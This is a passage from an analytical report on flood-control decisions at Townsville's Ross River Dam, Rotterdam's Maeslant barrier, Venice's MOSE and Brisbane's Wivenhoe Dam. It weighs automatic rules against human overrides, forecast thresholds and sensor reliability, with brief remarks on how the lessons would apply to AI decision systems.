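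On the morning of 3 February, the disaster management group discussed what to do when the lake reached 42.5 metres. Under the emergency plan, the gates would operate automatically from that level upwards unless the council overrode them again. The group decided to let the gates return to automatic control, and the switch happened at 12:24 pm. By then the heaviest rain of the event was falling, and the dam's gauge recorded 264 millimetres that day.

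At 2:00 pm Colin Bendall, a SunWater executive, warned officials that the lake was at 42.71 metres and rising rapidly. The middle gate would open fully at 42.75 metres. Council executives were meeting to consider a change of strategy, and SunWater was ready to carry one out. No new order came, and the gate opened within about half an hour. The outer gates were fully open by about 8:30 pm, and the release peaked later that night at 1,888 cubic metres a second.

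The largest release of the flood therefore happened under automatic control. The gates are designed to operate without approval, but Bendall's email gave the council a short time to stop the next step, much as with a system that acts unless vetoed. Stopping it would have been a far more dangerous override than opening the gates early. Water was entering the lake several times faster than it was leaving, and a rock-fill dam can fail if water flows over the top. The lake was still about five metres below the crest, but nobody knew how much more rain would fall.

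The last two periods of manual control came after the peak, so they could not have lowered it. On 4 February the council kept the gates fully open so they would not start closing while more heavy rain was possible. On 5 February it instead held them at 3.25 metres to limit erosion around the spillway and to prevent another sudden release, which would have forced residents who had returned home to evacuate again.

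### Whether the overrides helped

Caddis estimates that the flood was between a 500-year and a 1,000-year event. By mid-March people had lodged more than 25,500 insurance claims, worth over 1 billion Australian dollars, according to Townsville City Council. Some of the damage came from local rain that never passed through the dam, but many residents blamed the way the dam was run. In a survey for the Inspector-General, 24% of the Townsville residents questioned believed an earlier release would have made a difference to them or their property.

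To estimate the effect of the overrides, Caddis compared a computer model of the actual flood with one in which the gates followed standard procedures throughout. Peak water levels near the dam were the same in both. Further downstream, the standard procedures produced peaks up to 50 millimetres higher across much of the Gordon Creek area and up to 100 millimetres higher along one drain. They did not lower the peak in any area, so he concluded that manual operation had reduced flooding in some places without worsening it anywhere.

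A difference of 100 millimetres can decide whether water enters a house, but it is small compared with the effect of the dam. Caddis found that without the dam, water in the flooded areas would have been more than half a metre deeper, and the river would have carried more than twice the flow.

The difference in flood levels is also small enough for the model's assumptions to matter. The real gates open in steps, and the release stays roughly constant between steps. Caddis instead assumed that the release changes smoothly from one step to the next, which makes it too large while the lake is rising. The modelled alternative therefore released about 4% more water before the peak than the dam actually did. The automatic rule should, if anything, have released less, since the council was opening the gates early. Caddis acknowledges that the extra water may account for some of the difference in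 flood levels.

Another assumption works in the opposite direction. He used the lake levels recorded during the event, but without the early releases the lake would have been slightly higher and the final release slightly larger. The comparison leaves out this benefit of releasing early. Caddis argues that errors in the flood model have little effect on the comparison because both runs contain them. That's reasonable for errors such as a badly mapped river bed, but not for the extra 4%, which is in only one run.

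Part of the benefit may also have been luck. Under the standard procedures, the flood would have peaked in Townsville about an hour and a half earlier, and levels in the lower river depend heavily on the tide. The overrides may have moved the peak to a better point in the tide, but nothing in the council's orders suggests that it was aiming for one.

Two other estimates put the effect close to zero. SunWater's preliminary modelling found no measurable difference in the release from the dam. The council's own analysis found that manual control gave an "almost identical result" to the emergency plan. Both organisations had an interest in this answer, since residents might otherwise blame their decisions for the flood. But the council did not claim that its orders had saved homes, which would also have served its interests.

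The Inspector-General Emergency Management found that there would "arguably" have been more flooding without manual operation. Two findings later, the review states without that qualification that flexible operation of the dam reduced flooding. The first wording fits the evidence better, because it is fairly well established that the overrides did no harm at the peak, but the evidence that they helped is weak.

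### Why opening early did so little

The lake covers about 57 square kilometres when full, so lowering it noticeably means releasing a great deal of water. If the council's orders released an extra 100 cubic metres a second for 40 hours, the total would be 14.4 million cubic metres, enough to lower the full lake by about 25 centimetres. At the height of the storm, about 4,500 cubic metres a second was flowing in and about 1,000 was flowing out. At that rate, the lake would regain that water in about 70 minutes.

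Starting earlier would not have helped much either. Caddis considered a release from the moment the lake was full, at the highest rate that would not have flooded anyone. The river could carry 500 cubic metres a second and local streams were already adding 150, so the dam could have released 350. After 21 hours, the automatic rule would have released water faster than that anyway. By then the dam would have released about 26 million cubic metres, or roughly 3% of the 850 million that the council says flowed into the lake during the event. Caddis expected this to have a negligible effect on flood levels.

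A larger benefit would have required emptying part of the lake before it was full, based on a forecast. Townsville had been under water restrictions since 2016 after a long drought, and a false alarm would have left the city with less drinking water. The forecasts also predicted the size of the flood poorly. On the morning of 1 February, the first of SunWater's two forecasts gave a peak of 716 cubic metres a second, but the actual peak was more than two and a half times as large.

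Whether the council decided well on 1 February remains unclear, because Caddis ran his model only with the rain that fell. He didn't run it with the milder storms that the forecasts also allowed, in which opening early would have flooded low-lying streets unnecessarily. The council had some grounds for its choice, since it feared a flow of more than 1,877 cubic metres a second and the flow reached 1,888. It also limited the harm if it was wrong by keeping each manual release before the flood peak below the maximum that the latest one-in-four rainfall forecast implied. By the override arithmetic, a choice that does little harm when wrong doesn't have to be right very often, although this one also brought little benefit when it was right.

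### A faulty sensor and no spare

The automatic gates relied on an instrument that recorded the lake level, and the dam had no backup for it. Caddis found that the instrument appeared to have malfunctioned, with errors of up to 150 millimetres in either direction at times.

An error of that size matters because the last steps of the gate rule are large and close together. When Bendall sent his warning on 3 February, the recorded level was 42.71 metres. If the sensor's error was at its largest, the true level could have been from 42.56 to 42.86 metres, above or below the 42.75 metres at which the middle gate opens. The recorded peak was 43.03 metres, 30 millimetres above the level at which the outer gates open fully. A reading that was slightly too high could have fully opened them before the lake reached that level. Opening them fully adds roughly 500 cubic metres a second, about as much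 as the river can carry before it floods properties.

A failing sensor is one of the best reasons to override an automatic system. If the reading is wrong, the gates will move at the wrong time even when the rule is sound and the motors work. An AI model that takes its data from the same gauge would have the same problem, however sophisticated its forecast, unless it could recognise an implausible reading.

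However, the sensor does not seem to have prompted any of the four overrides. The council's orders refer to forecast rain, expected releases and downstream safety. The council still relied on the faulty sensor during manual control, because it used the lake level to decide when to return the gates to automatic. It set that level at 41.5 metres on 1 February and 42.5 metres on 3 February. An error of 150 millimetres could have made the switch too early or too late.

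Before operators can override a system because of a bad sensor, they have to know the sensor is bad. Rapid fluctuations are fairly easy to spot on a lake this large. Even with 4,500 cubic metres a second flowing in and every gate shut, the lake would take about half an hour to rise 150 millimetres, so a jump of that size within a few minutes must be an error. A constant error is much harder to detect without another measurement. A second sensor would show that one of the two was wrong, and a third would usually show which. Staff could also read a painted gauge on the dam wall, if they could see it at night in heavy rain.

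The poor record also made it harder to learn from the flood. Nobody measured the flow in the rivers above the dam, so Caddis had to work out the inflow from changes in the lake level. He did not run the full flood model for the early-release scenario, because the extra water was within the margin of error. A dam owner also needs a reliable sensor to judge afterwards whether an override helped.

### Callide Dam, where nobody intervened

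Callide Dam, also in Queensland and operated by SunWater, had similar gates that opened automatically as the lake rose. When the remains of Cyclone Marcia brought heavy rain in February 2015, the gates opened without any override, and water flooded farms and homes downstream. The official review found that operating the gates manually would have changed little.

People overruled the automatic gates at Townsville and left them alone at Callide, and in both cases reviewers concluded that the choice had made little difference to the flood. This suggests that arguments over who controls the gates can draw attention away from more important decisions, though two floods, at different dams and in different storms, are not enough to establish a general rule. At Callide, the warning to the wider public came about an hour late. The extra hour would not have saved houses, but it could have given families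 time to move their cars and leave by a dry road.

An advantage of manual control was that the state committee in Townsville could delay the first manual release until the mayor and chief executive confirmed that people downstream had been told. An automatic gate opens when the water reaches its trigger level, whether or not anyone has sent a warning. The people responsible for warnings therefore have to predict when the gate will open and act before then. SunWater did this on 3 February, when it told officials that the middle gate could open within an hour or two.

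### What the review asked for

The Inspector-General Emergency Management found that SunWater had complied with the emergency plan. It treated the council's four overrides as a flexible use of the plan, consistent with the plan's purpose of reducing harm to people and property. It also warned other dam owners against treating Townsville as a precedent. It said that operating outside the plan should be exceptional and should follow very careful consideration by expert engineers.

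The review recommended that the plan's next annual revision, to be done before the 2019–20 wet season, consider the potential effects of operating the gates outside automatic mode and whether to add any lessons from the flood. The council's own report on the event had made much the same recommendation. Neither document proposed banning manual control or set out when it would be justified.

Those conditions are worth writing down in advance. In 2019, officials had to work out during the flood who could give the order, whether the law allowed it, which contract clauses applied, and at what lake level the gates should return to automatic. The delay seems to have done no harm, but only because the lake rose fast enough for the gates to open anyway. In a faster flood, a council that needed 22 hours to approve an override would approve it too late.

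The council could go further and add the rain forecast to the gate rule, so that the gates opened early without anyone intervening. This would make the response faster and more predictable, but a bad forecast could flood streets without anyone approving the release. The modelling gives little reason to take that risk at Ross River Dam, where even 40 hours of early releases made a difference of at most 100 millimetres.

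## Rotterdam and Venice, and who decides to close a storm surge barrier

A storm surge barrier is a set of movable gates that stays open for ships and shuts when a storm pushes the sea towards a city. At Rotterdam, a computer decides when to shut the barrier, and a team of specialists stands by to stop the computer or take over from it. People make that decision at Venice, and on 8 December 2020 they left the gates open because the forecast was below their threshold, and the sea flooded the city.

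Neither barrier relies on a trained AI model for the decision. Rotterdam's computer applies fixed rules to a forecast, whereas the Townsville gates applied fixed rules to the current water level. Venice's officials had an ordinary tide forecast and an agreed threshold. The arguments about who should have authority and where to set the threshold apply equally to AI. The methods engineers used to check Rotterdam's software mostly don't apply to AI, because they require written rules.

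### How the Rotterdam computer closes the barrier

The Maeslant barrier crosses the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on opposite banks. The Maeslant barrier and the smaller Hartel barrier nearby together protect about two million people. The Dutch built the Maeslant barrier because strengthening the dikes through the old centres of Rotterdam and Dordrecht would have taken decades (Waasdorp, 2025, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*).

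The computer system, BOS, has the authority to close both barriers, although its name, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", suggests an adviser. According to CGI, the company that manages the software, BOS calculates the expected water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes, using readings from weather stations and buoys and the flow in the Rhine and the Meuse. It orders a closure if the forecast is above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, measured from the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level).

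BOS then has to time the closure, because a closed barrier also traps river water on the city's side. If the Rhine is carrying less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the gates can stay open until the sea passes 2 metres. At higher flows, BOS closes them at slack water, when the tide turns, which leaves more room behind the barrier for river water.

BOS operates the barrier's machinery through two other systems, according to *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025). BOS sends each major step to BesW, which controls the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesW sends commands to BesL, which drives the machines that push the gates into the channel. The gates then fill with water and sink to the bottom.

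Operators can intervene in this chain by sending commands to BesW by hand or by controlling individual devices locally. *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), an article in the Dutch water journal H2O, describes the barrier's first closure in a storm, on 8 November 2007. The computer ran the closure, but nearly 20 specialists were on site in case they had to switch to manual control. BOS calls in this team when the level at Rotterdam reaches 2.60 metres, well before it would order a closure.

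### Why the designers chose a machine

The usual explanation is that people make too many mistakes. CGI puts this most strongly on its web page, without citing a study: "It is scientifically proven that a human being fails once every 1,000 times". *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, by Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), made an earlier version of the claim. Two of the three worked for CMG, the company that built BOS and later became part of CGI. The paper says that for complex tasks, such as deciding when to close the barrier, "normal human beings have a failure probability of one in thousand". It mentions a "careful failure analysis" but gives no reference for the figure either.

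The figure may have come from a real analysis, but without that analysis it is only the contractor's claim. No single error rate could cover every decision anyway, because a rested official with a clear forecast and twelve hours to think will make fewer mistakes than a tired one looking at conflicting data.

The designers compared an unsourced error rate for people with a target for the BOS software that nobody could test directly. Chaudron and colleagues give the target as less than one failure in 10,000 to close the barrier when necessary, and less than one in 100,000 to open it when requested. CGI's page conflicts with this earlier paper, giving one in 100,000 as the limit for wrongly leaving the barrier open. CGI acknowledges that tests could not prove the required reliability, because they would take at least 2,000 years.

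The argument makes sense if the figures are right. The original requirement allowed the whole barrier at most one failure in 1,000 closures. A human decision-maker who failed once in 1,000 closures would use up that allowance, leaving none for a broken pump or a jammed door. If BOS met its target, it would use only a tenth of the allowance.

However, the barrier fell too far short of that requirement for the argument to stay as strong. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (de Deugd, 2006) reports that an official safety assessment found the barrier did not meet the standard, and studies the effects of it failing once in 100 closures instead. That rate is now the legal limit. A person who failed once in 1,000 times would use only a tenth of this allowance, the same share BOS was meant to use under the old limit.

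There are better reasons to give a machine this decision. The barrier was expected to close about once in ten years, so an official might face the choice once or twice in a career. Officials also get tired overnight, while BOS can keep recalculating the forecast. Automatic closure avoids the delay of finding out who has the authority to act, which took up much of the 22 hours before Townsville's first manual release. Officials may also worry about their careers. Closing the barrier stops traffic to one of the world's busiest ports, at a cost that CGI puts in the millions of euros, and an official who did that for a surge that never came might hesitate the next time.

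The engineers worked hard to make BOS trustworthy. They wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification, a mathematical description of what the program should do, and 450,000 lines of code. But Chaudron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not completely prove any line of the code correct. A later study cited by Beers and colleagues found discrepancies between the code and the specification of the component that checks for excessive water levels. A trained AI model would be even harder to check this way, because its behaviour could not be compared with a written rule for predicting the water level.

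### The closure of December 2023

Storm Pia reached the Dutch coast on 21 December 2023. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the barrier then closed automatically at its normal threshold for the first time since its completion in 1997. The forecast level had never exceeded that threshold before, so the 2007 closure must have used a lower one.

| Time | What happened |
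|---|---|
| About 1:00 am | BOS paged the operational team |
| About 3:00 am | The team was complete at all three control sites |
| 12:10 pm | The port received an advance warning |
| 4:30 pm | The port received the request to stop shipping |
| 6:30 pm | The signals at the Maeslant barrier turned red |
| 8:10 pm | The gates began to float out |
| About 9:30 pm | Both gates rested on the bottom |
| About 4:30 am | The gates were back in their docks |
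| About 5:00 am | Ships could use the channel again |

BOS controlled the whole closure. The team monitored it and was there to step in if BOS failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but neither happened. The barrier works much like a system that acts unless people veto it, and they had a long time to do so because the team assembled about 17 hours before the gates moved.

The national water management centre's official forecast for Rotterdam, issued at 10:00 that morning, was exactly 3.00 metres. The rule requires a forecast of more than 3.00 metres, so an official who applied it literally to the published forecast would have left the gates open. BOS closed the barrier because its own forecast was above 3 metres, though the storm report doesn't give the figure.

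A one-centimetre difference means very little in a forecast like this. The centre's standard allows the observed level to differ from the forecast by up to 65 centimetres. At the main coastal stations, the forecast errors for that storm ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high. When a forecast is this close to the threshold, the choice is nearly arbitrary, and a fixed rule is useful mainly because it avoids a long argument.

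It is hard to tell whether the closure was necessary, because Rotterdam's peak water level of 2.44 metres was measured with the gates shut. On the seaward side, at Hook of Holland, the water reached 3.13 metres, 3 centimetres above the forecast, so Rotterdam would probably have come close to 3.00 metres if the barrier had stayed open. Zijderveld and colleagues credit the closure with preventing serious trouble along the lower rivers, which were already running high.

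During the same storm, people controlled the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south. The system there was designed so that a computer model would recommend closing, and people would evaluate the advice and carry it out. At 10:11 am, an automatic message predicted a peak of 3.20 metres, above that barrier's threshold of 3.00. The team assembled and the barrier closed. Both arrangements worked with a clear forecast and most of a day to prepare, but this was an easy case for the human team because the forecast was 20 centimetres above the threshold.

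The closure also showed why the designers worried more about failing to open the barrier than about failing to close it. By about 2:00 am, the river had risen above the falling sea. Pressure from the river side can destroy the barrier, so the gates had to float up within hours. A person who overrode BOS to keep the gates shut, perhaps because the wind was still strong, could have caused more damage than the storm.

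### How far to trust the machine

The law allows the Maeslant barrier to fail at most once in 100 closures, and the Hartel barrier once in 10. At its maximum allowed rate, the Maeslant barrier would fail on average once in 1,000 years if it has to close once every ten years, but once in 100 years if rising seas made it close every year. A failure would not always cause a disaster, since there are dikes behind the barrier.

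The barrier closes too rarely for its record alone to show that it meets the limit. Even if the true failure rate were one in 100, there would be about a 5% chance of 300 successful closures in a row. With one full test closure a year, 300 closures would take about three centuries, and closing on a calm day is easier than closing in a storm. Engineers instead estimate the barrier's failure rate by combining estimated rates for each part of the system.

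*Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), by the Dutch government's advisory council on IT projects (Adviescollege ICT-toetsing), reviewed a plan to replace some of the barriers' control software. The council could trace none of about 2,100 incidents over twelve years to faults in the current software. It advised Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barriers, to keep that software unless it proved unreliable.

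But the council examined BesL, which drives the Maeslant gates in and out, and the software that controls the Hartel barrier. It did not examine BOS, which decides whether to close, or BesW, which runs most of the closing procedure. It also had access to only a small part of the log files, which it called a risk in itself. The finding is good evidence that the two systems the council examined carry out commands reliably, but it doesn't show whether BOS gives the right commands.

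BesW was a known concern at the time. Beers and colleagues translated its design into a formal model and found that, if some pumps failed, the design allowed more of the others to run than the power supply could support. When Rijkswaterstaat's planned upgrade to BesW fell behind schedule, the barrier's estimated chance of failure rose. To compensate, the agency added two team members for the storm seasons from October 2023 to April 2025, according to its contract notice, *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* (2023). The notice states that the team can intervene by hand and makes an important contribution to meeting the legal limit.

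The designers gave the decision to a machine because people seemed too unreliable, and a quarter of a century later the agency was relying on people to make up for problems with the machine. These choices can be consistent, because a person who fails once in 1,000 times may be too unreliable to decide alone but still be an excellent backup, provided that the person and the machine don't fail for the same reason.

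How much the backup helps depends on how often it works. Suppose the automatic system failed once in 50 closures, and the team rescued half of those failures. The barrier would then fail once in 100 closures and just meet the limit. If the team rescued only a quarter, the barrier would fail about once in 67 closures and exceed the limit. Waasdorp found that Rijkswaterstaat's analysts calculate the technical system's chance of failure, then lower it to allow for human interventions, without having verified how reliable those interventions are. He estimates that this and other omissions could make the true chance of failure up to ten times higher than the official estimate, or up to 50% lower. His thesis relies partly on expert judgement, but such a wide range suggests how little data there is.

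The team also needs a way to recognise a bad decision by BOS. Watching its screens isn't enough, because a bad forecast looks the same as a good one. The official forecast is a natural check, but in December 2023 it fell just on the other side of the closure threshold, and overriding BOS over such a small difference would have been foolish. Before the storm season, the team would need to agree how far apart the two forecasts must be before they treat the disagreement as a sign that BOS is wrong.

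### Venice, 8 December 2020

Venice's barrier, called MOSE, consists of 78 gates at the entrances to the lagoon around the city. It first kept the sea out of St Mark's Square on 3 October 2020 and was still in a test phase that December. At the time, Blitz Quotidiano quoted Cinzia Zincone, who headed the government's public works office for the region, as saying that the operators raised the gates when the forecast tide was 130 centimetres and gave the alert 48 hours ahead. Venice measures tides from a fixed local zero, not from street level, and the lowest parts of the city flood at well under 100 centimetres.

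On 7 December, experts from the city's tide centre and two national institutes met to agree on a forecast. Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020) puts the tide at 120 to 130 centimetres at 3:10 the next afternoon. It also warns that small weather systems over the Adriatic were hard to predict even at short notice, and that a tide above 130 centimetres could not be ruled out. Some press reports gave the forecast as up to 120 centimetres, the bottom of the official range.

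The operators left the gates down. The wind strengthened and the tide reached 138 centimetres. Campaign for Living Venice's *A dramatic situation at San Marco* (2020) quotes Zincone as saying that there had not been enough time to activate the barrier and that "we need to improve the protocol". Critics blamed the 130-centimetre rule, which Elisabetta Spitz, the government's special commissioner for MOSE, had announced. One of them, Stefano Boato, called the rule absurd because the city was already under water at that level.

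The operators had responded differently to similar forecasts during the preceding week. The Italian news agency ANSA (2020) reported on 1 December that they might raise the barrier the next day for a tide of 125 to 130 centimetres, and they did. They also announced a closure for the night of 5 December, after the forecast tide rose from 120–125 to 135 centimetres.

| High tide | Forecast | What the operators did |
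|---|---|---|
| 2 December, morning | 125–130 cm | Raised the barrier |
| 5 December, night | 120–125 cm at first, later 135 cm | Announced that they would raise it |
| 8 December, afternoon | 120–130 cm, possibly higher | Left it open |
| 9 December, morning | 125–130 cm | Raised it |

The forecast for 8 December was only slightly lower than those for 2 and 9 December, and it had the same upper end. The operators evidently had some discretion, or read the ranges differently from day to day. On 2 December the error was in the opposite direction, and the sea reached only 120 centimetres. That closure was a false alarm under the 130-centimetre rule, yet ANSA credited it with saving the city from flooding.

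### What a threshold costs

By the cost-loss rule, Venice was not cautious enough, although its officials seemed too cautious because they were slow to use new machinery and to close the lagoon to ships.

Forecast uncertainty explains only part of the mistake. Even a tide of 125 centimetres, the middle of the range, would have flooded much of the city. The chance of a damaging tide was close to 100%, so the rule made sense only if closing the barrier cost more than the damage from a flood of that size.

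Whether operators should close the barrier depends on what a closure costs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tide of 125 centimetres does 2 million euros of damage that the barrier could prevent, and a tide of 138 does 10 million. If the chance of the higher tide is one in five, leaving the barrier open costs 3.6 million on average. If a closure costs 1 million, the operators should close the barrier even if they are certain that the tide will stop at 125. If a closure costs 5 million, they should leave it open, although one time in five the city will suffer the worse flood and people will call the decision a blunder.

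Closing the barrier costs money for fuel and wages, and during a test phase it also risks damaging gates that engineers don't yet fully understand. It cuts off ships and changes how water and sediment move through the lagoon. Noventa's thesis at the University of Padua uses simulations of 2020 to 2023 to study how closures affect the sediment that waves stir up from the shallow bed. These drawbacks grow quickly as the closure threshold falls, because moderate tides are much more common than extreme ones.

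Espansione TV reported that the body coordinating the project had decided, on Spitz's suggestion, to lower the threshold for raising the gates to a forecast of 120 centimetres from the following autumn. Even the low end of the 7 December 2020 forecast would have met that threshold. In December 2022, the sea reached 117 centimetres at an offshore platform and as much as 128 at the lagoon's edge, but the barrier held the water in the city to 82, according to ANSA (2022). The forecast for the next day was 105 centimetres, and the operators did not plan to raise the gates.

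Leaving Venice's barrier open for a tide of 105 centimetres may well be right, even though the lowest squares would flood. If such a tide did 200,000 euros of preventable damage and a closure cost 1 million, each closure would waste 800,000 euros, and ten a year would waste 8 million. This excessive caution would be hard to notice, because the squares would stay dry and nobody would complain.

The balance is different at Rotterdam, because each closure stops traffic to a huge port. The Maeslant barrier there was designed to close about once in ten years, while smaller barriers such as the one on the Thames were designed for no more than two or three closures a year, according to *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019). Venice's operators carried out or announced three closures in eight days.

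Lowering Rotterdam's threshold could also make the city less safe in some storms. Van den Brink and de Goederen note that closing the barrier may damage it, and that a second surge could arrive before the repairs are finished. Sewberath-Misser (2022) adds that more frequent closures wear out the components. However, Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* examined whether a lower threshold of 2.80 metres could compensate for a barrier that fails more often than its designers intended. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how reliable the gates are.

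### Would a machine have saved Venice?

A computer following the same rule would probably have left Venice's gates open too, because the forecast was 120 to 130 centimetres and the threshold was 130, unless someone had programmed it to use the top of the range. A person could read the warning that the tide might go higher and decide to close the gates anyway. The people in charge had that freedom, or something close to it, but didn't use it.

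BOS's more useful advantage is that it can decide late. At Rotterdam, the request to stop shipping went out less than four hours before the gates moved. Until then, a new forecast came every ten minutes and could still have changed the plan. Venice required 48 hours' notice, so the operators needed to act on a forecast from 6 December, a day before the experts issued theirs. The experts' next meeting was due at noon on 8 December, about three hours before the expected peak and too late to give notice.

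The gates may need far less than 48 hours' notice. The operators raised them again on the night after the flood, although crews may already have been on alert for the next tide. Much of the notice period could therefore be for assembling crews and warning ships. Rotterdam handles this with two thresholds. BOS calls the team at 2.60 metres but closes the barrier only above 3.00, so most alerts keep a few specialists up for the night without stopping ships. If Venice had put its crews and the port on standby for any forecast above 110 centimetres, the operators could have waited to see what the wind did on the afternoon of 8 December before deciding, with or without a computer.

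## Brisbane 2011, when dam engineers' use of forecasts went to court

The four engineers who controlled the dams above Brisbane in January 2011 had a manual, a computer model of the rivers, rainfall forecasts and a good deal more discretion than Venice's officials, who had a single threshold to apply. They released little water until heavy rain was already filling the reservoir, and then had to release so much that it added to a flood building downstream. Thousands of property owners sued, and the courts had to decide whether failing to act on a forecast was negligent.

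Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issued the forecasts, and the model was an ordinary simulation that used readings from rain and river gauges. Both belong in the first of the four grades of authority, because they only informed the engineers. Although neither involved AI, an operator who disregards an AI forecast could face much the same questions in court.

### A manual they had to follow

Wivenhoe Dam holds back the Brisbane River, and the smaller Somerset Dam releases water into Wivenhoe's lake from upstream. Both store drinking water and reduce floods. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (Ford and Gardner, 2021) describes the layout. Wivenhoe's lake holds the water supply up to 67.0 metres and has room for another 1,180 million cubic metres of floodwater between there and 75.7 metres. At that level, the first of three earth embankments is designed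 to wash away, and nobody can control the water that escapes. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, where Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River flow in with no large dam to hold them back.

Seqwater, a public water authority, owned both dams and employed two of the four engineers. SunWater, which operated the Townsville gates in 2019, employed the senior engineer under a contract with Seqwater. The State of Queensland employed the fourth.

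The manual gave them four strategies for Wivenhoe.

| Strategy | When it applied | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Predicted lake level above 67.25 m | Keep rural bridges open |
| W2 | Predicted level above 68.5 m, river flows downstream below the damaging level | Move from protecting bridges to protecting the city |
| W3 | Predicted level above 68.5 m, river flows downstream above the damaging level | Protect urban areas |
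| W4 | Predicted level above 74 m | Protect the dam |

The damaging flow was 4,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill, a gauge just upstream of the city. The engineers could not open the gates for flood control until the lake had actually passed 67.25 metres.

Much of the case depended on the word "predicted" in the manual. An earlier version had used the observed lake level. The version in force in 2011, which the engineers had helped to write, used a predicted level based on the "best forecast rainfall". The engineers still had to judge which forecast to use and how much water to release.

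The trial judge explained in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2019) that the manual mostly lacked the force of law. But a statute protected a dam owner who followed it from liability for honest acts done without negligence. The manual also did much to define reasonable care, because all the relevant experts agreed that flood engineers had to follow it even if they disagreed with it. Seqwater accepted in its *Defence of the First Defendant* that the manual governed flood releases from Somerset Dam, but the two sides disagreed about what it meant.

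### The cost of releasing early

At Townsville, early releases did little because the storm could refill the space in about an hour. At Wivenhoe, by contrast, the engineers would have freed about 346 million cubic metres, more than a quarter of the flood storage, if they had released an extra 2,000 cubic metres a second for 48 hours. Even with inflow exceeding outflow by 8,000 cubic metres a second, that space would have taken 12 hours to refill.

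A release that large would have flooded the rural bridges. The highest of them, at Mt Crosby, goes under at about 1,900 cubic metres a second. People who depend on the bridges would have been cut off, possibly for a storm that didn't arrive. South East Queensland had also had a severe drought between 2001 and 2008, so nobody wanted to waste drinking water. That concern applied mainly on 2 January, when the lake was only 10 centimetres above its full supply level. By 8 January it was 1.5 metres above, and the engineers could have released a lot of water without drawing on the city's supply.

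An early release could also have caused the flood it was meant to prevent. Water from Wivenhoe takes about 16 hours to reach the mouth of the Bremer and another 10 to reach central Brisbane. If the heavy rain had fallen downstream of the dam instead of upstream, the released water would have added to flooding from the tributaries, and the engineers could not have stopped it.

By waiting for "rain on the ground", their term for rain that had already fallen, the engineers avoid acting on a false alarm. But when the rain does come, the lake has less room for it, and they may have to make their largest releases just as the tributaries peak.

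The manual ranks preventing urban flooding above keeping bridges open, so it works as a rough cost-loss rule. If the extra storage would prevent a hundred times as much damage as closing the bridges caused, releasing water early was worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flood was above 1%. The engineers could therefore have had strong doubts about the forecast and still had reason to act on it.

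### From 2 to 12 January

The flood followed a wet December, when the engineers had already released large amounts of water. Ford and Gardner reconstruct the sequence of events from the court records.

| Time | Lake level | Forecast or model run | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 67.10 m | Under 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, 2–10 mm in four days | Shut the gates and declared the December flood event over |
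| 3 January | Below 67.25 m | Up to 150 mm in three days | Left the gates shut |
| 6 January, 6:00 am | 67.31 m | Up to 150 mm in two days | Called in staff, planned a release, then postponed it |
| 7 January, 3:00 pm | About 68 m | 155–350 mm in five days | Began releasing water |
| 8 January, 8:00 am | 68.52 m | The model had predicted 68.51 m that afternoon | Kept increasing the release, to about 1,240 m³/s by 2:00 pm |
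| 9 January, 3:00 pm | About 68.7 m | 40–60 mm in 24 hours, 50–300 mm in four days | Held the release at about 1,400 m³/s |
| 9 January, 9:00 pm | 69.1 m | A peak of 73.0 m, then 75.11 m with forecast rain | Planned to release more in the morning |
| 10 January, noon | 72.07 m | Inflow had passed 10,000 m³/s | Releasing 2,053 m³/s, with further gate openings on hold |
| 11 January, 7:00 pm | 74.97 m | Inflow had peaked at 11,561 m³/s | Releasing 7,464 m³/s |

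The engineers closed the gates on 2 January partly so that volunteers could rescue lungfish from the pool below the spillway. On 6 January they put off the planned release because Lockyer Creek was rising and they wanted to keep Burtons Bridge open. They began releasing the next afternoon, after natural flows had submerged the bridge.

On the evening of 9 January, the predicted peak lake level depended greatly on the rainfall used in the model. The engineers first expected a peak of 73.0 metres, after up to 140 millimetres of rain in six hours. A run that included the latest forecast predicted 75.11 metres, above the 74 metres at which protecting the dam became the priority. The lake eventually reached 74.97 metres.

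Early on 10 January, a senior manager at Brisbane City Council rang the engineers to say that damage in the city would begin at 3,500 cubic metres a second, not the 4,000 in the manual. He later warned that even 3,500 would fully submerge more than 300 properties. The engineers stopped opening the gates for about five hours. In doing so, they overrode the manual's threshold on the basis of local knowledge, and the two courts later disagreed about whether this was reasonable.

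On 12 January the flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700 cubic metres a second. Releases from Wivenhoe accounted for 39% to 51% of the peak, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

### The trial judge finds negligence

Rodriguez & Sons, which had a sporting goods shop in a flooded Brisbane shopping centre, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. Queensland had no suitable class action law at the time, which is probably why the case went to a court in Sydney. The plaintiffs sued the engineers' three employers, not the engineers themselves.

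In November 2019, Justice Beech-Jones found all three employers liable. He accepted that forecasts were uncertain, but thought the manual had largely settled whether to use them, because it acknowledged the uncertainty and still required their use.

The judge found that the engineers had "in substance" ignored the forecasts, never choosing a strategy or increasing a release because of rain that had yet to fall above the dams. Their employers replied that the engineers had used forecasts for "situational awareness" and to reduce releases when the tributaries might rise. The judge saw this as part of the problem, because the engineers allowed for forecast rain below the dams, which was a reason to release less, but not for forecast rain above them, which was a reason to release more. They also planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead, which was too short for dams and rivers of that size.

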